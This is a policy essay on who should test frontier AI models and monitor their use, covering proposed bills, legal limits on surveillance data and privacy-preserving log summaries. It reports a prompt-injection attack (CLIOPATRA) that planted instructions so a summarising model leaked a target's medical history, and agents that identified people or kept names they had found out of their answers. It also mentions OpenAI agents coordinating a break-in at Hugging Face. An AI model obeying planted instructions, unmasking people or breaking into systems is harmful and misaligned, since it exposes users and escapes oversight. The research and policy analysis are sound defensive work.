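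The biggest pitfall is that auditors may depend financially on the companies they audit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on outside vendors that the companies picked. The White House Accord leaves this unchanged, because each company hires its own auditor. An AI auditor also has only about five frontier developers as possible clients, so losing one may mean losing a fifth of the market, whereas an accountancy firm that offends one company has thousands of others to work for.

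The Institute for Security and Technology argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its comments on a policy blueprint, that there are so few developers that the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. The institute adds that requiring testing through CAISI would be effective only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The centre probably doesn't have them on $15 million a year.

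The Federation of American Scientists has two proposals for separating the auditor from the developer's money. One is the clearinghouse, which would accredit evaluators and fund them. The other would send the NSA's classified tests to federally funded research centres, nonprofit laboratories such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that work mainly for government agencies. Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) sets out the steps:

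1. The agencies named in the June order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a research centre.
3. The centre tests the model in a secure environment and keeps full logs.
4. It reports, for each standard, whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or falls into an undetermined category.
5. The NSA's director reads the report and decides.

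The main benefit would be the written report. If the director labelled a model dangerous after a centre had found it below the threshold, an inspector or a congressional committee with clearances could ask why. The federation estimates that the first year would cost $30 million to $75 million, two to five times CAISI's whole budget.

The federation also argues that the centres would have no stake in the result because developers do not fund them. This is only partly right, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would fund them, and the centres must fully disclose their work to the agency that sponsors them. They would be well protected from pressure by developers but not from pressure by the Pentagon. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a developer might reasonably worry more about pressure from the Pentagon.

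The federation cites the programme that checks cloud services for government use as a model. In that programme, outside assessors test the services and officials decide whether to approve them. Cloud companies pay the assessors, so the precedent supports separating testing from approval but provides little evidence about the assessors' independence.

A smaller recommendation, from the Federation of American Scientists, is that NIST publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. CISA set up a similar partnership in 2021 without clear criteria, and its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies. CISA's own advisory committee later asked for more transparency. Vague criteria would let officials give companies they like early access to the strongest models.

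### The three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who should do the testing.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test | What a developer must do |
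|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Submit to evaluation, but meet no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Meet government safety standards before using a model internally or releasing it |

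None of the three puts the NSA in the lead, whereas the June order in effect does. Their sponsors, and Hashim and colleagues, describe them as dealing with models and the companies that build them, not with customers.

The FRONTIER Act relies most on auditors. Under the version introduced in July, as summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would each have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. The drafters evidently saw the problem with developers paying their own verifiers, but an annual report would only measure it.

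The July version provides for more outside review of the government. A provisional order restricting a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department told it to cut off foreign users of Fable 5. The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal agency to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could probably avoid this limit by citing another reason, such as the risk of foreign access.

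Schiff wrote in September that one of the most promising ideas was to put "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The MONITOR Act combines outside verifiers with a licensing requirement. Licensing is the surest way to keep a dangerous model off the market, but it also gives whoever controls the regulator leverage over every developer, including those that have refused other government requests.

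Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models become more capable, and would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Jacobs defended it by saying "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Using government evaluators would solve the auditors' problem, since the companies would not be choosing them. But the evaluations would require far more people than CAISI has, and most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

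Federal staff working inside the companies would also be close to the logs, and may well ask to see them once a model is in use. Of the three bills, this one therefore most needs a clear rule about what the evaluators may see.

Many advocacy groups agree with the broad direction. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders in September. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and for standards set by government rather than companies.

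### State regulators and cloud companies

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on frontier safety reports, audits and incident reporting. None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws. State laws help keep monitoring independent, because the White House cannot order California's emergency office to stop publishing. They have also sometimes covered more than federal proposals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a federal draft from earlier in the year left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer, which the state laws include.

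States have few specialists and little access to classified information, so they are not well equipped to test models for hacking ability. They are better suited to collecting incident reports and fining companies that hide incidents. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out its law to affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad, which makes the state's decisions about who may read the reports more important.

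Cloud companies are the obvious operators of compute monitoring because they already know who rents their chips, but a government body has to check their records from time to time. Cloud companies earn money from the customers they would be reporting, and some of the largest also build frontier models, so they would be gathering information about competitors. Suppliers can also fail to notice where their products end up. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a customer called Megaspeed, and he said he had not known. The Commerce Department's export-control branch is a reasonable choice to check the records because its job already includes finding out whether restricted technology has reached a foreign buyer.

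### Developers and their users' conversations

Developers are much better suited to monitoring how their models are used than to testing those models. A developer loses money if it finds that its new model is too dangerous to sell. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which is evidence against leaving safety tests to the company alone. Even developers that ask for regulation have an interest in keeping it mild. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop a dangerous release.

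The conflict of interest is milder when a developer looks for misuse, because it gains little from a handful of hackers' subscriptions and could lose a great deal if they caused a disaster. The developer already holds the conversations, so nobody has to make a second copy. It can also respond to a doubtful case by closing an account, which is unpleasant for an innocent user but much less serious than a criminal investigation.

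However, a developer answers to almost nobody for its mistakes. The Fourth Amendment generally does not bind it, no inspector general reads its files, and it writes the terms of service that are supposed to bind it. Courts and auditors oversee public agencies, which arguably makes them safer, but the FBI had that oversight when its staff ran improper searches of Section 702 data. The overseers discovered the searches but did not prevent them, and the FBI could run them only because it had the data.

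The government still has information that developers need, and it can share that information without taking their logs. For example, it can warn a developer that a foreign hacking group uses certain internet addresses and let the company search its own accounts. The same approach suits propaganda campaigns, where intelligence agencies can often identify the people behind an operation abroad.

But officials could misuse this channel too. If they gave an AI developer a list of Americans' names, as they once gave the NSA under MINARET, a private company would be searching for people on a government watch list. Nobody could challenge the list in court without first finding out about it.

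### Whether companies can check the government

Leaving the logs with developers protects users from the government only if developers resist improper demands. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains why they might in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018). He wrote it after Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Modern surveillance depends on a few large companies, which have reasons not to cooperate. Customers may leave a company that seems too close to the authorities, and many of the people who run these companies care about privacy.

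Rozenshtein describes three ways companies resist. They insist on proper legal orders and fight doubtful ones in court, design products that leave less for the government to collect, and campaign for stricter laws. In doing so, they bring in judges and legislators who might otherwise never hear about a programme. Rozenshtein does not think resistance is always good, because a company that makes its product impossible to search can also block a search under a valid warrant.

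Several recent events fit the argument. For example, Google and Yahoo encrypted the links between their data centres, Google decided to keep location records on people's phones, and OpenAI insists on a warrant or its equivalent before disclosing conversations.

The older cases fit Rozenshtein's account badly. The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK and the phone companies after 2006 cooperated for years. Yahoo fought a forerunner of Section 702 and lost in the surveillance court in 2008, but its customers did not learn of this until years later. Because these programmes were secret, the public could not punish the companies that helped or reward the one that refused. The commercial incentive Rozenshtein describes depends on customers knowing what companies do, which secret surveillance is designed to prevent.

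Anthropic's refusal to drop its limit on mass surveillance of Americans brought its dispute with the Pentagon before judges and the public, much as Rozenshtein would expect. But Apple and Google had something the government could not get elsewhere, their customers' phones and records. Anthropic was selling a tool for analysing data the government already held, and the Pentagon could buy a similar one from another company. A developer is probably a stronger check when officials want its users' conversations than when they want its model.

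Public opinion doesn't always favour resistance, either. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the pressure on OpenAI was to tell the police more. Few customers will leave a company for reporting someone who seems violent, even if most of the people it reports turn out to be harmless.

Developers also want favours from the government. The Brennan Center notes that some have made large donations to Trump or projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. It adds that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has shown the rest of the industry what can happen to a company that refuses. A licensing system like the MONITOR Act's would give developers another reason not to dispute a surveillance demand, because the same government would decide whether they could release their next models.

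## Writing limits and checking that they hold

If a developer gives in to an improper demand, its users are protected only by the limits in laws, contracts and the operator's own rules. Past cases and current proposals rely on eight such limits: a written purpose, separation of the bodies that test models from those that police people, warrants, retention limits, expiry dates, contract terms, published statistics and a right to sue. Most have failed in predictable ways, so drafters of new ones can guard against those failures.

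### A written purpose and the European rule

An inspector can check a use against a written purpose only if the purpose is narrow enough to exclude some uses. The nuclear-test treaty is that narrow, though its sensors would protect people even without the text. MINARET's 1969 charter failed in the usual way, because the agency that ran the watch lists also rewrote their purpose, which then covered Americans with no foreign connection.

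A single adjective can also make a stated purpose meaningless. In June 2026 President Trump replaced President Biden's rules on AI in national security with his own memorandum. According to the White House, agencies will never use AI to conduct "unlawful surveillance against the American people". But "unlawful" is as weak a limit here as "lawful" was in the Pentagon's contract terms. Just Security objects that the memorandum does not explain how agencies should carry out its promises on civil liberties. A useful statement of purpose would name the data, the people whose accounts the tool may examine, the decisions that may follow and the prohibited uses.

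European law tries to hold organisations to the purpose for which they collected data, a principle called purpose limitation. Organisations covered by the General Data Protection Regulation judge whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one by considering how closely the two are linked, the context in which they collected the data, how sensitive it is, the consequences for the people the data is about, and any safeguards. A separate directive lets the police reuse data for another policing purpose if a law allows it and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. Neither law covers national security, because the EU treaties leave it to the member states.

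The EU's AI Act has the same gap. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under its preamble, such a system does come under the Act if someone uses it, even temporarily, for law enforcement or another purpose outside the exemption. In principle this addresses mission creep, but a domestic intelligence service that watches a protest movement can describe the work as national security and stay outside the Act. Britain has a similar gap. Privacy International found that when the government does regulate AI, it still exempts its intelligence agencies from many rules.

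### Separation and the German rule on sharing data

Separating offices does little good if they can share files. ICE's deportation officers and criminal investigators belong to different branches, but agents used the investigators' software against relatives of migrant children. CAISI shares a department with the officials who enforce export controls, so a developer cannot be sure that testers won't share what they learn with those officials.

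Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has therefore applied the separation of intelligence services and police to their data as well as their offices. The separation stems from experience with the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, according to *German secret service law does not have to go into the shredder* (2022). The court explained its reasoning in *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 April 2013* (2013), on a shared counter-terrorism database. Intelligence services may collect information early, secretly and on little evidence, but they cannot arrest anyone. The police can use force, but they must generally act openly and on specific grounds. If the services could hand over everything, the police would get the results of secret collection without meeting their own conditions. "The legal order does not allow for a secret police," the judges wrote. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate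 of 26 April 2022* (2022), on Bavaria's domestic intelligence service, concludes that looser rules for collecting data require strict rules for sharing it.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaint challenging the sharing of personal data* (2022) applies the court's test of "hypothetical recollection". The service may pass information on only if the receiving authority could lawfully have collected it itself, for the new purpose, by equally intrusive means. Prosecutors may receive it only for particularly serious crimes, and only if specific facts support the suspicion. Police trying to prevent harm may receive it only if there is an identifiable danger to something especially important, such as a person's life. The law must also require officials to document each transfer and its legal basis. The court found that parts of the federal law failed this test and gave legislators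 until the end of 2023 to replace them.

A similar rule covers bulk foreign surveillance, according to headnotes published by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight. The rule exempts reports that only give the government political intelligence.

The German rule may lead cautious officials to withhold too much. The man who brought the 2022 case had a conviction connected with the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007. Inquiries into the murders partly blamed intelligence offices and police for not sharing what they knew. The rule itself may not be at fault, since it allows sharing about murder. American law has no general equivalent. If an American agency that saw developers' logs had to follow the German test, it could tell the police about a planned bombing but not about a planned march.

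### Warrants, deletion and expiry dates

A warrant gives the decision to a judge who gains nothing from the search. Judges do sometimes refuse, as the surveillance court did when the government first asked to collect intelligence on drugs. Judicial approval failed with cell-site simulators and Pegasus because officials did not tell judges which tool they would use. A law can fix this by requiring every application to name the tool, explain how it works and give its error rate. Data that an agency buys or a company volunteers is harder to deal with, because officials get it without applying to a judge. Whether officials need a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about Americans is still in dispute.

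Retention limits are probably the most reliable of the eight, because no later official can search data that no longer exists. Google's change to Location History had that effect on geofence warrants. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024), police must in principle delete personal data once they have finished the case for which they collected it. That can remove data sooner than a fixed period would, but it is harder to check, because someone has to decide that the case is over.

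Exceptions are the main weakness in limits on how long data can be kept. A senior official can keep information about Americans beyond the usual five years by determining in writing that it serves an intelligence requirement. Courts can also order companies to keep data, as one did with OpenAI in the *New York Times* case.

An expiry date forces legislators to vote on a power again. Congress reformed Section 702 in 2024 largely because the law was due to expire. But collection continued after the law's repeal because the court's approvals remained in force. An expiry clause should therefore end those approvals too, and state what happens to the data already collected.

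### Contract terms, statistics and lawsuits

A contract term is hard to enforce if one side cannot see what the other is doing, as with Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance. OpenAI says its own Pentagon agreement bans mass domestic surveillance. But Just Security points out that the government does not count buying data from brokers, or collecting Americans' messages under foreign-intelligence powers, as domestic surveillance. The June 2026 memorandum further weakens suppliers' position by telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on without prior approval. Commanders have good reason to want that, but a supplier that discovered a breach could not respond by switching off the model.

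Published statistics can give the public and Congress a baseline, as the counts of FBI searches did. But they leave out anything the agency does not define as a search, such as use of the FBI's filter tool. Totals can also be too broad. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 63,000 a day. Readers cannot tell from that total how many of the accounts belonged to foreign states or how many bans were mistakes. If one ban in a hundred was a mistake, that would be 114,000 accounts.

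American courts have mostly turned away people who suspect surveillance but cannot prove that it harmed them, as in *Laird v. Tatum*. In 2013, by contrast, the German court heard a man's challenge to the counter-terrorism database because he could not reliably find out whether his data was in it. The judges could then examine the whole statute.

In the United States, the Privacy Act lets citizens and permanent residents sue over the misuse of federal records, but the Supreme Court held in 2012 that they can recover only proven financial losses. People listed in a file on protesters rarely have such losses. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act* that the act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight. A right to sue would be more useful if agencies had to notify people afterwards and pay fixed damages.

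### How language models weaken the older rules

Minimization rules rely on analysts having limited time, hidden names staying hidden and every search leaving a search term behind. None of this is safe to assume once an agency uses language models. *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief has said AI tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks.

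Just Security explains how the five-year limit could remain in force but apply to much less data. A model can read far more intercepted messages than human analysts can, and write a reason for keeping each one. A senior official still has to sign, but someone who signs 480 justifications in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. Analysts may also mark more messages as valuable because a model might find something in them later.

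Masking could fail too. An analyst who wants the name behind a label such as "named U.S. person #1" has to make a request, which the agency records. But a model that compares several reports might identify the person from the other details, without any request.

Models can also get round the rules on search terms by searching for meaning instead of names. The German counter-terrorism case offers a partial answer. The court ruled that, except in emergencies, a search of the sensitive part of the database by characteristics such as religion and training may return only a file number and the agency that holds the file, not a name. The same design would suit a developer's logs. An official could learn how many accounts matched a description, but would need a warrant to find out whose they were. The Federal Constitutional Court (2023) also ruled against a Hesse law on automated analysis of police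 data, and allowed the police to continue the analysis only under conditions until legislators replaced the law.

Congress has not dealt with the use of AI on Section 702 data, and anything the surveillance court has decided about it is classified. Just Security recommends that Congress require agencies to show that their rules on retention, masking and searches still work when the agencies use language models.

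### Experiments on putting names back

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily models can identify the people behind anonymous text. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), and 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

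In a second test, software had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts in a pool of about 89,000. When the researchers limited it to high-confidence guesses, so that 99% were right, it found 45.1% of the matches. An older method that compares details such as employers and cities found 0.1%.

These users were probably easy to identify because they had never tried to hide, and the researchers concede that success rates could be lower for other people. But the agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists, with only two wrong guesses, from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some details. The researchers had to judge those matches by hand, so that count is less certain.

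Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that AI agents recovered 79.2% of identities from a sparse version of the anonymous Netflix ratings dataset, against 56.0% for an older matching method. The agents sometimes linked people to records without being asked to, so an analyst working with masked reports might learn a name without trying.

Wen and Li (2026) tested the defences in *AgentDoxx*. They generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had hosted question sessions on Reddit, so they knew each person's identity. They tried 15 model set-ups, and the best five named 47% to 48% of the people. Masking the names in the text did not help much. In a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, at least one of several models still succeeded 85.3% of the time, though a single model would do worse.

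Telling the models to protect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching, which an auditor who read only the answers would miss.

None of these experiments used masked intelligence reports. Such reports may contain less text about each person, which would make identification harder, but an agency can search far more than the public web.

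### Summaries instead of conversations

A developer can tell the public or the government how people misuse its models without showing anyone a conversation. Anthropic does this with a tool called Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar conversations and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
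3. A model writes a description of each group, again without private details.
4. Another check by a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information reached Clio's final descriptions. In a separate test on 19,476 synthetic chats, Clio assigned topics with 94% accuracy.

For safety investigations, however, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. The company discloses this and has a good reason for it, since one investigation found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, which no single conversation would have revealed. But changing a few settings turns a research tool that hides individuals into an investigative tool that identifies them, so the limits on such a tool have to cover its settings.

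The protections also depend on models following instructions, which an attacker can exploit. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations. Their attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted just enough similar conversations to form a group with the target's. The planted text contained instructions for the summarising model to reveal the target's details. The attack extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases, almost always correctly, and the built-in privacy check did not reliably catch it.

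Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) argues that this attack is impractical in real use, because the attacker would not know a study's questions or dates and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Anthropic also reports that specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from published summaries and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not rule out their attack, because it did not cover people who plant conversations to expose someone. They have a point, though an official who wanted one person's conversations would have easier ways to get them.

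Google researchers have built an alternative with a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S, a method M must satisfy:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The guarantee holds even if a model fails to notice private details. Google has since applied Urania to real users' prompts, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Because the method hides individuals by design, it cannot find a spy, but it would suit public statistics on misuse.

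Summaries can also let outsiders do their own research. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran studies designed by groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR, each on about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, the company could object to the groups' findings only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy. Auditors could use a similar arrangement to study which kinds of harmless conversation a developer's monitoring flags.

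### What to log, publish and audit

An auditor needs records that the operator cannot edit or leave incomplete. For every use of a monitoring tool, the log should contain:

- who used it, for what purpose and under which legal power;
- the tool's version and threshold, and the accounts it covered;
- the search term or, for a language model, the full prompt and every record the model opened, including those it left out of its answer;
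- what the human reviewer decided, and who received the result.

A second body should hold a copy of the log. The log will list people someone found suspicious, so it needs its own access rules and deletion date.

The operator can publish counts without naming anyone or revealing how the tool works. The most useful are the numbers of accounts it scanned, flagged, read, closed and reported to the police, along with confirmed mistakes. It should count government requests separately from its own checks and explain how it defines each count. The German court required similar reports to parliament and the public on what the counter-terrorism database contained and how agencies used it.

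The court also wanted audits at least about every two years, because people who do not know they are in a database cannot defend themselves. That may be too slow, since MINARET outgrew its original purpose in less than two years. The Justice Department must audit each FBI search for an American within 180 days. For a developer's logs, random checks every three months and a full outside audit every year seem reasonable. Auditors should also occasionally send fake improper requests to see whether staff refuse them.

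Some changes should trigger a review before they take effect:

- The tool will cover a new group of people, or look for something new.
- A new body will receive the results, as the narcotics bureau did from the NSA.
- A technical upgrade makes new searches possible, as magnetic tape did for SHAMROCK.
- Staff get another way into the same data, as with the FBI's filter tool.
- An emergency justifies an exception, in which case the review can follow within days.

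### The state of the overseers

These checks depend on oversight bodies, and the American ones became much weaker in 2025 and 2026. PCLOB needs three of its five members for a quorum, so President Trump's dismissals left it without one. Two of the dismissed members sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had earlier exposed the failures in the phone-records programme, ruled that their dismissal was unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The case was still under way in November 2026, when James (2026) wrote in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that it could affect other agencies too.

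Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. That March, DHS cut nearly all the staff of its civil rights office, which investigated complaints against the department. *The Anti-Corruption Tracker* (Schulkin, Markopoulos and Nir, 2026) lists more of these changes.

The administration argues that the president must be able to control officials who exercise executive power. Whether or not that is right, an inspector whom the president can dismiss is a weak check on something the president wants. At least one overseer should be someone the president cannot dismiss, such as a court or the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Democrats will run the committees of both houses from January 2027, so congressional oversight will probably become stricter, at least while the president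 is a Republican.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer builds a classifier to find accounts run by foreign governments. It flags accounts that share payment cards, log in at the same hours and ask for many versions of one political message. It works well on 400 known accounts, and staff check each flagged account before closing it.

Two years later, activists plan protests against new data centres in a dozen cities, and federal officials suspect that foreign money is behind the protests. The officials send the developer a list of 3,000 organisers and ask it to run the classifier on their accounts. They want the names and conversations of everyone the classifier flags.

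The classifier would do badly on this list, because organisers also share payment cards, work the same evenings and ask for many versions of one message. If it flagged 5% of them, officials would receive 150 names, possibly none of them foreign agents.

| Limit | Effect as usually written | Wording that would stop the request |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose | None if it reads "countering foreign influence", since officials allege a foreign link | Staff may not run the tool on names a government supplies |
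| Separation | Agents cannot run the classifier, but can ask for its results | Police may receive only what they could lawfully have collected themselves |
| Warrant | Protects conversations if officials lack probable cause, but not against the scan | Officials need a warrant before asking for a scan of a named person |
| Retention | Protects only conversations the developer has already deleted | None, but quick deletion leaves less to scan |
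| Expiry date | None unless the permission has run out | Permission ends when the group of people changes |
| Contract terms | Depends on the developer's willingness to refuse | Terms of service promise users that the developer will refuse such lists |
| Statistics | None; 150 names disappear in a total of millions | None, but a separate count of government requests would expose it |
| Right to sue | None; the organisers never find out | Notice to everyone scanned, which a judge may delay, and fixed damages |

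The developer would have good legal grounds to refuse. If the 1986 communications act covers chatbots, planning a protest is not an emergency under it. A developer that scanned the list might also count as the government's agent. It is less clear whether the act protects a flag alone, which is based on the conversation but contains none of its words.

Officials could also avoid using a list by sending the developer examples of "foreign narratives", including the claim that data centres raise electricity bills, and suggesting that it add them to the classifier's training data. Foreign propagandists may well repeat that claim, but so do many Americans. The classifier would then flag organisers whom nobody had named, and the developer's staff might report some of them to the FBI on their own initiative. Neither the rules against government lists nor a requirement to get a warrant for a named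 person would apply.

A review before the change takes effect could still catch it. The reviewer would run the old and new versions on the same sample of ordinary domestic accounts, without acting on the results. If the old version flagged one in 1,000 people who had complained about their electricity bills and the new version flagged one in 50, the developer would have to explain the difference before using the new version.
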